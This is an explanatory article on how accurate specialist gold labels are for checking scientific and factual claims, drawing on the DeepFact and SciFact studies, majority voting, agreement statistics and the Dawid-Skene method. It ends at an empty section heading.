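# How reliable expert labels are for checking complex factual claims

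## What an expert label is and how it can be wrong

An expert label is a specialist's verdict on a single claim or answer, for example that the scientific literature does or does not support it. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers collect these labels to score their systems, and a label they treat as the truth when scoring is called a gold label. Much of this scoring involves either language models that write technical text or verifiers, which are AI systems that judge whether evidence supports a claim. A verifier that disagrees with the gold label loses a point, even when the verifier is right and the specialist is wrong. The scores are therefore only as reliable as the specialists' verdicts, and how often those are right depends a good deal on what the specialists are asked to do.

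### One claim from start to finish

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked specialists to check sentences from deep research reports, the long, cited reports that an AI agent writes after searching many sources. One report, on long-acting injections that protect against HIV, included the claim that, according to the PILLAR trial in 2024, 75% of American participants preferred injectable cabotegravir to daily pills because it was more convenient and carried less stigma. The report gave a citation for this claim.

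The trial, year, country, percentage, two reasons and source in that sentence could each be wrong. The specialist first needs the surrounding report to understand the sentence's many abbreviations and bare reference number, and then checks the sources. The cited source was a press release from the drug's maker, ViiV Healthcare, about how well the injection worked in two other groups of patients. It did not mention PILLAR, the 75% or the reasons. The registry ClinicalTrials.gov listed PILLAR as still running, with completion expected in December 2025. Other trials had found similar preferences, so the general claim may well be true. The verdict was still *contradictory*, because the sentence ties the number to a particular trial, year and source.

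That verdict is debatable. Researchers can publish interim results while a trial is still running, and a press release that omits a figure doesn't support it, but doesn't refute it either. A different specialist might have chosen *inconclusive*. The published verdict also comes from the last of several rounds in which the specialists saw evidence gathered by AI agents, so it illustrates the steps of the work better than what a person finds alone.

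### The rules for a verdict

Huang and colleagues adapted their rules from VeriScore, an earlier automatic fact-checker, and applied them to whole sentences.

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported | Sources cover every factual part of the sentence, directly or by a valid inference, and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part. |
| Inconclusive | No part meets the test for *contradictory*, but at least one lacks both support and credible refutation, or the evidence on it conflicts without a clear resolution. |
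| Contradictory | A reliable source refutes at least one part, and no equally strong source supports that part. |

Headings, opinions and other sentences with nothing to check get the label *none*. Any other sentence fails if one part of it does. For example, another report in the same project said that an AI research agent called DeepResearcher was tested on "multi-hop" question sets such as Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Multi-hop questions require the reader to combine several facts. The agent's developers did use all three sets, but Natural Questions consists mainly of questions with a single-fact answer, so the specialist labelled the sentence *contradictory*. Huang and colleagues' verifier missed this and marked the sentence as supported.

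This strict rule makes labelling harder than it looks. For illustration, if a specialist wrongly faulted a true part one time in twenty, independently for each part, a true sentence with six parts would be labelled *supported* only about 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power). When only one part is false, the specialist usually has to notice that part to reach the right verdict.

When Huang and colleagues compare verifiers, they merge *inconclusive* and *contradictory* into *unsupported*, so the disagreement over PILLAR would not have changed any verifier's score.

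### Why specialists, and what their labels are for

Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fact or Fiction* that crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks, can verify political claims, but that scientific claims need people with extensive knowledge of the field. One of their examples is a claim that a pair of antiviral drugs produced favourable clinical responses against coronavirus. The supporting abstract reports a fall in viral load without mentioning a favourable response, so the reader has to know that the fall counts as one.

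According to *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), language models now handle much of the simple annotation that once needed crowds, and attention has moved to expert-level tasks and how best to use scarce expert time. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) is a typical example. It tests models on datasets from specialised fields, where crowd workers might not give satisfactory labels, and treats the existing expert labels as ground truth without checking them. It recruited no new annotators, on the grounds that the original ones were highly selected and qualified.

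Studies differ in whom they count as an expert. The claim checkers for SciFact, a dataset built by Wadden and colleagues, were three specialists in language processing, five undergraduates in the life sciences and five graduate students. Its successor, *SciFact-Open* (2022), used three professional annotators with undergraduate degrees in fields related to biology. Huang and colleagues recruited current PhD students who had published as first author on the topic, after finding in a pilot that faculty members had broad knowledge but were often less attuned to fine detail.

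The most direct use of the labels is to score verifiers by the share of claims on which their verdicts match the expert's. Experts also judge whole reports by filling in rubrics or choosing the better of two. The labels are also used to train models. Wadden and colleagues split SciFact's 1,409 claims into 809 for training, 300 for development and 300 for the final test. Given the relevant sentences, a model trained only on Wikipedia claims chose the right label for 67.6% of the development items, and further training on SciFact raised this to 81.9%. The gain is real, but the same pool of annotators labeled both the training and evaluation claims. If they shared a habit of misreading, a model that learned it would score better for it.

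### Accuracy, agreement and self-consistency

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the truth. To measure it, researchers must know the truth from a source other than the labels they are testing. Huang and colleagues hid claims whose correct verdict they had already established among the ordinary ones. Their specialists, working unaided, labeled 60.8% of these known-answer claims correctly.

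Agreement is how often two or more annotators give the same item the same label. Measuring it requires only a second annotator, and researchers often use it as a proxy for accuracy. They usually correct it for chance with a statistic called kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Self-consistency is how often one annotator gives the same item the same label when labeling it again.

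Annotators can easily agree with each other and still be wrong. Two annotators who make the same mistakes on 40 claims out of 100 agree perfectly but are only 60% accurate. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators whose field was slightly off the topic often deferred to the first, which raised agreement but not correctness. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) warn in *Beyond Agreement*, a paper on educational data, that high agreement can hide shallow or flawed annotation. They also cite a project in which the kappa between experts rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after the experts discussed their disagreements. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but the second figure no longer measures agreement between independent judgments.

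Conversely, annotators can be accurate and still have a low kappa. In an invented example, 96 of 100 claims are true and four are false. One annotator marks four claims as unsupported, two of which are false. A second annotator also marks four, catching the other two false claims and faulting two different true ones. Each annotator is 96% accurate, and they agree on 92 claims. But because nearly all their labels are "supported", chance alone would produce about 92.3% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero.

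Self-consistency is no safer as a guide, because an annotator who has misunderstood a rule will probably misunderstand it the same way next month. A strict annotator and a lenient one can each repeat their own labels and still disagree with each other. Huang and colleagues report self-consistency of 92.7% after about a month, but the specialists could see the AI agents' verdicts and reasons while relabelling, which may account for some of the consistency. Inconsistency is not always a fault either. An important new trial can lead two specialists to change the same verdict, so that each contradicts their own earlier label even though they agreed with each other both before and after the trial.

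### Mistaken labels, outdated labels and loose claims

SciFact contains labels that are wrong for different reasons. Its annotators wrote claims from sentences in which one scientific article cites another, without seeing the cited article's abstract. Other annotators then read that abstract and decided whether it supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information. If it supported or refuted the claim, they marked the sentences that showed this. They did not decide whether the claim was true, which Wadden and colleagues say would require a systematic review by a team of experts.

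Huang and colleagues built a verifier to judge whether claims are true by searching the wider literature. They ran it on SciFact and inspected the items where its verdict differed from the label. Some differed only because the verdict and the label were answers to different questions, but at least one label was wrong on any interpretation.

That item is the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer", which SciFact labels as supported. CHEK2 is a gene that helps to stop damaged cells from dividing. The label is based on the abstract of a 2006 paper by Einarsdóttir, Humphreys and colleagues. *Linkage Disequilibrium Mapping of CHEK2* compared 1,577 women with breast cancer and 1,513 without, and found no convincing association between the disease and any *common* variant of the gene. One rare mutation, 1100delC, appeared in 0.7% of the patients and 0.4% of the others, an odds ratio of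 2.26. The confidence interval, 0.99 to 5.15, just includes 1, which would mean no effect, so these data alone don't settle whether the mutation is associated with the disease. But the abstract opens with the gene's established role in breast cancer and returns to it in the conclusion. Anyone who read the whole abstract carefully should have rejected the claim, so the expert made a mistake and the label was already wrong when it was assigned.

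The second claim is that current or "remote" (past) use of medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. SciFact also labels this claim *supported*. The study, published in 2011, covered 443,198 American adults and counted heart attacks, strokes and sudden cardiac deaths. Current users had a somewhat lower rate of these events than nonusers (a ratio of 0.83, which the researchers attributed to healthier people taking the drugs) and about the same rate as past users. The label was a fair reading of the study's abstract. But median follow-up was 1.3 years and median current use was about four months, so the effects of long-term use remain uncertain from this study.

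Later studies on that question had mixed results. *Risk of Cardiovascular Diseases Associated With Medications Used in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 19 studies, found no significant association between the medications and cardiovascular disease, but called for more evidence on long-term risk. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Medications and Long-Term Risk of Cardiovascular Diseases* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) followed Swedish patients for up to 14 years. It found that taking medication for more than five years was associated with 23% higher odds of cardiovascular disease and 80% higher odds of hypertension.

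Huang and colleagues attribute this conflict to newer evidence, and their verifier called the claim false. That verdict is too strong, because Zhang and colleagues found no significant increase in ischaemic heart disease or cerebrovascular disease, the categories closest to the heart attacks and strokes of the original study. The newest large study does not settle the question either. *Methylphenidate and Long‐Term Risk of Cardiovascular Diseases* (Berthod, Loppinet and colleagues, 2026) found a clearly raised risk among French users of the most common ADHD drug, but four fifths of them were children. The users also had higher rates of 13 out of 26 conditions that the drug should not affect, which suggests that they differed from the comparison group in other ways. Under the DeepFact rules, the claim would now probably be *inconclusive*. The SciFact label is out of date through no one's fault,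 since SciFact appeared three years before the Swedish study.

The problem with the third item, "Bone marrow cells contribute to adult macrophage compartments," is its wording. Macrophages are immune cells that live in the tissues and swallow microbes and debris. SciFact labels the claim as refuted, based on an experiment with bone marrow transplants. When the donor's cells developed poorly, the recipient's own macrophages multiplied instead, which suggests that marrow adds little. That is the accepted view for many tissues. According to the review *Macrophage variants in laboratory research*, most resident macrophage populations form before birth and then renew themselves, with limited help from the marrow. In the gut, however, monocytes from the marrow constantly replace the macrophages, and the deeper layer of the skin also keeps recruiting monocytes, according to another review, *Ontogeny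 of Tissue-Resident Macrophages*.

So the claim is true if "contribute" means contributing some amount to at least one tissue, but it is misleading as a general rule. The specialist who re-examined the item called it true, though the original annotator had reason to call it refuted by that one abstract. The main problem is that the claim specifies neither a tissue nor an amount, which may partly result from how SciFact was built. Citing sentences usually agree with the articles they cite, so Wadden and colleagues had a language-processing expert write negations of existing claims to obtain refuted ones. This claim is probably the negation of a narrower statement that marrow contributes little.

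Readers can tell these cases apart because SciFact includes the sentences each verdict is based on. Huang and colleagues also examined ExpertQA, a set of specialists' questions with AI answers, and Factcheck-Bench, which covers AI answers to general questions. Neither includes the evidence behind each verdict, so a reader who disagrees with a label often cannot find out whether the annotator misread a source or interpreted the claim differently.

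## What wrong labels do to scores, and what extra labels can repair

Suppose a verifier sorts claims into supported and unsupported and is right on a share *a* of them, while a share *g* of the gold labels are right. The verifier scores a point whenever its verdict matches the label. That happens when both are right, but also when both are wrong, because with only two possible verdicts two wrong ones must match. If the verifier's errors are independent of the experts' errors, both are right on *ag* of the claims and both are wrong on (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*). The measured score *m* is the sum:

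*m* = *ag* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*)

The table applies this formula to labels that are 85% and 61% accurate. Huang and colleagues measured about 61% accuracy for specialists working unaided.

| Verifier's true accuracy | Score against labels that are 85% accurate | Score against labels that are 61% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 61% |
| 90% | 78% | 58.8% |
| 80% | 71% | 56.6% |

The ceiling on scores falls to the accuracy of the labels, and every gap between verifiers is multiplied by 2*g* − 1. A ten-point difference in true accuracy becomes seven points in the middle column and about two in the right-hand one. Smaller gaps are also harder to distinguish from chance. When two verifiers judge the same claims and the gap between them is multiplied by *f*, researchers need about 1/*f*² times as many claims to detect it. That is twice as many with the better labels and about 21 times as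 many with the worse ones.

Anyone who knows *g* can correct for this by solving for *a*, which gives *a* = (*m* + *g* − 1)/(2*g* − 1). A score of 78% against labels that are 85% accurate becomes 90%. But if the labels were only 80% accurate, the same score would imply a true accuracy of 97%, so the correction needs an accurate estimate of *g*.

### When the verifier makes the expert's mistakes

The wrong labels discussed so far affect every verifier equally, so they bring the scores closer together but change the ranking only by chance. If a verifier tends to make the same mistakes as the expert, wrong labels raise its score relative to the others and can distort the ranking systematically.

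If 150 of 1,000 claims have wrong labels, a perfect verifier matches the other 850 labels and scores 85%. Suppose a second verifier is also right on those 850 claims but repeats the expert's mistake on 100 of the 150 mislabelled ones. Its true accuracy is 90%, but it matches 950 labels and so scores 95%, ten points higher than the perfect verifier.

More generally, if the verifier and the label are both wrong on a share *s* of the claims, the score is *a* + *g* − 1 + 2*s*. If two verifiers are equally accurate but one shares the expert's error on an extra 5% of the claims, that one scores ten points higher. A score well above *g* is a partial warning sign, because no verifier should score much above *g* when errors are independent. A score of 95% against labels believed to be 85% accurate means either that the errors overlap or that the labels are better than people thought.

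Model errors are likely to overlap with label errors when the same people wrote the training and test labels, as with SciFact. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a current example, in which the same generator produced both sets of labels, so both contained the same kind of error. A second, independent labeller disagreed with 37 of the test labels. The trained model, Laya, missed the official label on 39.9% of those items and on 12.2% of the rest, so its errors were more common where the labels were doubtful. Even so, accepting either labeller's answer would have raised Laya's accuracy only from 86.9% to 88.0%. This check can't detect mistakes that Laya and both labellers shared.

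The wrong labels in that project also had a pattern. In 18 of the 33 multiple-choice questions where the second labeller disagreed with the official answer, it chose the option most easily confused with that answer, about twice as often as random errors would produce. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for AI systems. If flawed questions cluster in certain subjects or kinds of reasoning, they can favour some families of models over others. Correcting the flaws changed scores by 7 to 10 points on average for the eight models they tested.

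### What a majority vote buys

The usual remedy is to have several experts label each claim and use the majority verdict as the gold label. How well this works depends on where the errors come from. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides label error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing noise such as fatigue. A claim like "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" is so ambiguous that several careful annotators may make the same mistake. An annotator with no medical knowledge may consistently reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. A distracted annotator may correctly accept that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then reject it on a second pass. Voting averages out distraction, and it averages out personal tendencies if the annotators have different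 ones, but it does little about mistakes caused by the claim itself.

For the errors that do average out, the arithmetic is simple. If three experts are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general version for any odd number of labellers, which adds up the probabilities of every outcome with more right labels than wrong ones. It produces these figures:

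| Accuracy of each expert | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 61% | 66% | 70% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

Using three experts who are each right 80% of the time is clearly worthwhile, since taking their majority label raises the factor 2*g* − 1 from 0.60 to 0.79. If each is right only 61% of the time, using three triples the work but makes the majority label only five points more accurate than a single expert's, and reaching 90% would take more than thirty experts. Adding experts therefore improves labels slowly on hard claims, where improvement is most needed. If each expert is right less than half the time, adding more makes the majority label less accurate.

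When experts differ in accuracy, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best expert alone. Sheng and colleagues work out the case of three labellers whose accuracies are evenly spaced. With experts at 70%, 75% and 80%, the majority is right 84.5% of the time, which is better than the best of them. With experts at 60%, 75% and 90%, the majority is right 85.5% of the time, so it would be better to use the best expert alone, if researchers knew who that was.

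### Experts who are wrong together

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that a larger group is more likely to choose correctly between two options if its members vote independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. As the group grows, its probability of being right approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls the promise of near-infallible large groups untenable, mainly because votes are almost never independent in the sense required.

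Experts who work separately and never confer may still not be independent, because they share evidence, concepts, methods and ways of searching. If one specialist is wrong about a claim because the most prominent review article is wrong, a second specialist who finds that article will probably be wrong too. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) argues that this describes many expert panels as well as courtrooms. The panel members are independent only conditional on the shared evidence, so adding members brings the verdict closer to the best reading of that evidence, which may be wrong.

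Majority voting therefore helps only on claims where experts are more than 50% accurate, and an average can hide the claims where they are not. Suppose that specialists are 90% accurate on four fifths of the claims but only 30% accurate on the remaining fifth, which are misleading. Their overall accuracy is 78%. If they were 78% accurate on every claim, a majority of five would be right 93% of the time. Instead it is right 82.6% of the time, because voting raises accuracy on the easy claims and lowers it on the misleading ones. With eleven experts the figure drops to 81.5%, and with ever larger panels it falls towards 80%, the share of claims that are not misleading.

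The CHEK2 claim in SciFact may well be the kind that misleads labelers. The abstract's main result is that there was no convincing association for common variants, which would lead a second hurried reader to the same wrong label as the first.

A recent study of AI judges found that overlap can greatly reduce the value of extra labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using three datasets with 100 human annotations per item. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. In a standard formula from survey sampling, *n* measurements with an average correlation *r* are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Nine judges would be worth two if *r* were about 0.44, and at that correlation no panel of any size would be worth more than 2.3. Kohli's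 result doesn't provide a figure for human specialists, who may overlap less than language models that learned from much the same text.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Two experts who label the same claims also provide a measure of agreement, and under strict assumptions it can be converted into accuracy. If both are right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, they agree on a share *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the claims. Agreement of 75% then implies that *p* is about 85%. (The equation has a second solution, about 15%, since two people who are nearly always wrong agree just as often. Ordinarily one can rule that out.)

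The two experts' errors may overlap. The experts disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on a share *e* of the claims, and both are wrong together on a share *s*, they disagree on 2(*e* − *s*). Agreement of 75% means that *e* − *s* is 12.5%, but it does not determine *s*. If the errors were independent, *s* would be about 2% and each expert would be about 85% accurate, as above. If both experts were wrong together on 15% of the claims, each would be only 72.5% accurate, but they would still agree on 75% of the claims.

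Agreement does set an upper limit on accuracy. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove that if one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, the average accuracy of a large group of annotators is at most roughly the square root of their average agreement. If average agreement is 75%, for example, the limit is about 86.6%. For two equally accurate annotators, the limit holds without approximation. Shared errors can't break the limit, because they only put the annotators' true accuracy further below it.

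Xu and colleagues also give a lower limit for an AI system's true accuracy. It is at least the system's rate of agreement with the labels, provided that on wrongly labelled items the system is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Together, the two limits can show that a system is better than the people who labelled its test. If annotators agree on 75% of items and a system matches their combined labels on 90%, the system must be more accurate than the average annotator. Using this method, with an allowance for sample size, they concluded that by 2021 some models for judging sentiment and for inference between sentences were already more accurate than the average human annotator.

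The proviso matters a great deal for claim checking. The verifier with 90% true accuracy and a 95% score violates this proviso because it gives the wrong answer on two thirds of the mislabelled claims. A system trained on the annotators' own labels might do the same, and the agreement figures would not show it.

Researchers more often report kappa or the closely related Krippendorff's alpha. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives both formulas, which differ only in how they calculate chance agreement. Kappa multiplies the two annotators' rates of using each label, then adds the products. Alpha pools the labels of all annotators, squares the overall rate of each label, then adds the squares. If one expert marks 80% of claims as supported, another marks 60%, and they agree on 70%, chance agreement is 56% for kappa and 58% for alpha, so kappa is about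 0.32 and alpha about 0.29.

Kappa also depends on how many of the claims are true, which is why the two annotators in the earlier example could each be 96% accurate with a kappa below zero. For two experts who are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, kappa is 0.64 if half the claims are true and 0.25 if 95% are. Passonneau and Carpenter get a value just below zero for the second case, but they put agreement at 90%, while independent errors would give 82%. Shared mistakes can also raise agreement. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a collection of texts, which one of them helped build, in which annotators marked names. The annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names, and each name that two of them missed counted as agreement.

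### Estimating error rates without known answers

When no one knows the right answers, treating one person's labels as correct biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. Walter and Irwig make this point about medical diagnosis, using the example of assuming that a senior clinician never errs, at least relative to junior students. Using a single expert's label as the gold label rests on the same assumption.

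Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to do without it. Their problem was patient records, where several doctors may record the same fact differently and the true answer is not available. The method estimates the error rates and the true answers together, each from the other. For claims with two possible labels, it goes like this:

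1. Start from the raw votes. If two of three experts marked a claim as supported, give it a provisional probability of two thirds of being supported.
2. Treat these probabilities as the truth for the moment. Work out how often each expert errs on supported claims and, separately, on unsupported ones, and what share of all claims is supported.
3. Go back to each claim and recompute its probability by Bayes's rule. For each possible true label, multiply its overall share by the chance that each expert would have given the verdict they did give, then compare the two products.
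4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The data-labelling company Toloka calls step 2 the M-step and step 3 the E-step in its software documentation. Together, the two steps make up the "EM algorithm" in the original paper's title. Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure".

An example from Passonneau and Carpenter, adapted here to claims, illustrates step 3. Suppose 20% of claims are unsupported. Experts A and B mark a claim as unsupported, and expert C marks it as supported. A catches 75% of unsupported claims but also faults 40% of supported ones. B's figures are 65% and 30%. C passes 80% of supported claims and only 10% of unsupported ones. If the claim is unsupported, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.00975. If it is supported, the product is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.0768. The claim is therefore about 89% likely to be supported, despite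 the two-to-one vote against it. A and B fault so many supported claims that their verdicts are weak evidence, while C rarely passes an unsupported one.

The method uses each expert's pattern of errors, so even a heavily biased expert can be informative. An expert who gives the same mix of labels regardless of the correct answer adds no information, and the calculation cancels those labels out.

The method needs several labels per claim, or at least a good deal of overlap between experts, so it can't be used on a dataset with one expert per claim. With two experts and two possible labels, the data contain three independent numbers, because the shares of the four possible pairs of verdicts must add up to one. But there are five unknowns: two error rates for each expert and the share of claims that are supported. With three experts, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, which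 is why *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for three observers.

It also relies on assumptions that may not hold for factual claims. Each claim must have one true label. Most experts must be better than chance, or the method can reverse the true labels. An expert's error rates must be the same for every claim with the same true label, so no supported claim can be harder to label than another. Most importantly, the experts' errors must be independent given the true label. If all three experts believe the same misleading abstract, the calculation treats their agreement as strong evidence and gives the wrong label high confidence.

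In their main study, Passonneau and Carpenter asked crowd workers which dictionary sense a word had in each of about 1,000 sentences, for 45 words, and collected up to 25 labels per sentence. Trained students had often disagreed on the same words, with an alpha below 0.5 for 20 of them. Yet for 42 of the 45 words, the model fitted to the crowd's labels assigned at least 80% of the sentences a sense with more than 99% probability. This is encouraging evidence that many mediocre labels can be useful together, but the 99% is the model's own estimate, and the model leaves out item difficulty, though Passonneau and Carpenter say including it would have been more realistic. For the verb "meet", most crowd workers often chose one sense where the students had chosen another, and a later edition of the dictionary dropped the sense the crowd preferred. Perhaps neither group was wrong and the two senses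 were never properly distinct.

A fourth expert allows a partial check. Each group of three experts produces a separate set of estimates, so there are four sets to compare. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) tested this with AI classifiers and found that the sets conflicted when the errors were strongly correlated and matched when they were not. A mistake that all four experts make on the same claims could still go undetected, because it would affect every group of three. Finding such a mistake requires evidence from outside the labels, such as items with known answers.

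### A second label or a new claim

With a fixed number of expert labels, researchers can collect several for some claims or just one each for a larger set of claims. The right choice depends on whether the labels are for training a system or scoring it.

To study how wrong labels affect training, Sheng and colleagues took 12 datasets with known answers and flipped labels at random to imitate annotators of a given accuracy. They then trained a simple classifier and tested it against the true labels. On a mushroom dataset with 100 examples and labels that were 60% accurate, relabelling those examples improved the classifier more than adding new ones. With only 50 examples and labels that were 80% accurate, adding new examples helped more. So a second label helps more when labels are poor and the classifier would gain little from further examples.

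The value of extra labels also depends on the relative cost of examples and labels. When obtaining an unlabelled example cost three times as much as labelling it, and labels were 60% accurate, giving every example five labels beat giving it one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. In claim checking, the costs are usually reversed, because an AI system can produce new claims for almost nothing while the expert's verdict is expensive.

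Choosing which items to relabel can also improve accuracy. Sheng and colleagues chose items using a rule that combined the uncertainty left by an item's labels with the classifier's uncertainty about it. Average accuracy was 79.5%, against 73.7% for relabelling every item in turn. Relabelling the items on which annotators disagreed did worse in the long run than relabelling in turn, because many labels went to a few contested items and none went to items where the first annotators had all made the same mistake. Such items are common when labels are poor. If true and false are equally likely and each annotator is 60% accurate, three matching labels are still wrong 23% of the time.

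These gains come from simulations in which annotators made independent errors and every item was equally hard. Sheng and colleagues name both assumptions as limitations, and both probably make relabelling look more effective than it would be with real specialists.

Researchers can also pay for better labels rather than more of them. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at a notional $1 each with weak ones at $0.10 for training language models on five sets of questions with two possible answers. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, and buying only good ones worked best above $1,024.

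For scoring, it is generally better to label new claims than to add labels to old ones. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that the best way to find the better of two classifiers is to spend the budget on one label each for more items. The formulas above help show why. Suppose the experts are 80% accurate and the budget is 300 labels. With one label on each of 300 claims, the measured gap between two verifiers is 0.60 of its true size. With three labels on each of 100 claims, it is 0.79. But the ability to detect a gap grows with its measured size times the square root of the number of claims, which is 10.4 for single labels and 7.9 for triple labels. At 61% accuracy, single labels are still better, with 3.8 against 3.2.

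*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result using real annotations of emotion in conversations, where the aim was to predict how a whole panel of annotators would label each item. A second extra label on an item helped less than half as much as the first. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed labeling budget across items worked better than concentrating it on fewer items, and the difference was significant in 14.

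None of this applies to errors that a verifier shares with the experts. In the example of the 1,000 claims, the verifier that is right 90% of the time scores 95%, while the perfect one scores 85%. With a million claims labelled by the same experts, the gap would still be ten points, and the wrong ranking would only look more certain. A second expert helps with these errors only by correctly labelling claims that the first got wrong.

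## The test of PhD specialists on claims in their own field

The 61% figure in the tables above comes from one experiment, which Huang and colleagues released in March 2026 and published that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They point out that researchers rarely measure experts' accuracy directly. This experiment did so by using hidden claims with known answers.

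Much of the test's design favoured the specialists. They worked in their own narrow fields, on questions they had written and reports they had picked, yet they still got 39% of the hidden claims wrong. Most of the hidden claims were false, so the specialists' error rate on ordinary claims may differ.

### Recruitment, questions and reports

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students through universities. The students needed first-author publications and experience reviewing papers in their field. The fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the researchers' account for a general audience, also lists computer science, but in-house annotators checked the computer science reports, which form a separate validation set.

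Each recruit first did a short exercise on general topics to learn the label definitions. Pay averaged about $30 an hour, more than research assistants earn locally, and depended on passing a check against the hidden claims. These terms were meant to keep people careful throughout a long job, because in the pilot a single hard claim could take hours and attention faded as a session went on.

Each specialist chose two or three narrow subtopics that they had published on or knew well, and wrote six research questions about them. Each question had to require several sources and be answerable from the public literature. The specialists could not ask for predictions, opinions or proposals for untried experiments. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then generated requests for missing details, and the researchers used the replies to make each prompt more specific.

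OpenAI's Deep Research, Google's Gemini Deep Research, and OpenDeepResearch (running on the open-weight model Qwen-32B) each wrote two reports for every specialist. From each system, the specialist kept the report they felt most confident they could verify. The test set has 15 reports, three per specialist, so it apparently involved five specialists, one per field.

A report of this kind can contain hundreds of checkable claims. Huang and colleagues sampled about 40 from each, favouring claims that were important and likely to be wrong. They rated importance from 1 to 5 by how much the report's argument would suffer without the claim. Their example quotas take 40% of the sample from the top level, 35% from the next, 20% from the middle, 5% from minor context and none from irrelevant sentences. To find claims likely to be wrong, they had an AI agent check them beforehand and gave extra weight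 to those it judged unsupported. The specialists therefore saw mostly important claims, and probably a higher share of errors than a random sample would contain.

The specialist gave a verdict on each sentence and marked their confidence as certain, confident or uncertain. At this stage they saw no verdicts from AI agents.

### How the known answers were made

Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 had known answers. Huang and colleagues made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence from a report. The other 23 were supported claims that were narrow enough, and cited clearly enough, for someone to confirm them from the source.

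The planted errors imitate mistakes that AI-written reports make in collecting evidence, in analysing it or in generalising from it. One collection error is in a report on antibiotic resistance in soil. The original sentence cited Guo and colleagues (2025) for the claim that transposons, pieces of DNA that can move around the genome, amplify acquired resistance. It cited Forsberg and colleagues (2012) for the claim that the resistance genes some soil bacteria naturally carry are less mobile but can persist for decades. The altered sentence only swaps the two citations.

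Both papers are plausible sources for either statement, so the new sentence reads as well as the old one. To catch the error, a specialist has to remember who found what or open at least one of the papers. The change doesn't affect the biology, so someone who checked only the biology would have passed the claim. Under the DeepFact rules that is a mistake, because a false attribution is enough to make the sentence unsupported.

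An analysis error from the same field overstates how common resistance genes are. The original reported between one resistance gene per 100,000 copies of a standard bacterial marker gene and one per 1,000, and summarized this as about one per 1,000 cells. The altered version gives 0.1–0.3%, or one cell in 300, which roughly triples the apparent prevalence. The original summary was already imprecise, because one in 1,000 is the top of the reported range.

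The generalisation error comes from a report on language learning. The original described a study of 245 people using the app Duolingo, in which "grit" (perseverance in learning the language) was among the factors associated with better listening scores, though motivation and age also played roles. The altered version says grit is the primary factor and the other two have little influence. The title of the cited article names both grit and age as predictors of attrition, so the reference alone makes the altered sentence look doubtful. It also makes the original look a little doubtful, because attrition means dropping out of a course, which is a different outcome from a listening score.

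When researchers plant an error, they know the answer without relying on another expert's label. A mistake already in the original usually doesn't matter, because the altered sentence is wrong either way. But an alteration can accidentally correct an existing mistake. If the soil report had already mixed up its two papers, swapping them would have corrected the sentence, and the answer key would be wrong.

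### 87 right out of 143

Working without AI help, the specialists gave the right verdict on 87 of the 143 items (60.8%), even though, as Huang and colleagues note, they were highly confident in their labels. This general observation doesn't show whether verdicts marked *certain* were more accurate than those marked *uncertain*. Dataset builders could use low confidence to decide which labels to recheck only if they were.

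A faulty answer key could also produce a low score. About a month after the last round of labelling, the researchers showed the specialists the known-answer items, explained how they had made them, and asked whether the specialists agreed with the answers. The specialists agreed with all but one (99.3%). This check was not blind, and it is much easier to accept that a sentence contains an error when someone points to it. Even so, the specialists had some reason to object, because 13 of their verdicts still differed from the key after the later rounds, in which they judged evidence gathered by AI and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. They must have changed their minds and accepted the key's answer on at least 12 of those.

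The answer key would have to contain many errors for the specialists' true accuracy to be much higher than measured. If ten of its 143 answers were wrong, and the specialists had been right on all ten, their accuracy would rise only to about 68%.

### How the share of false claims affects the figure

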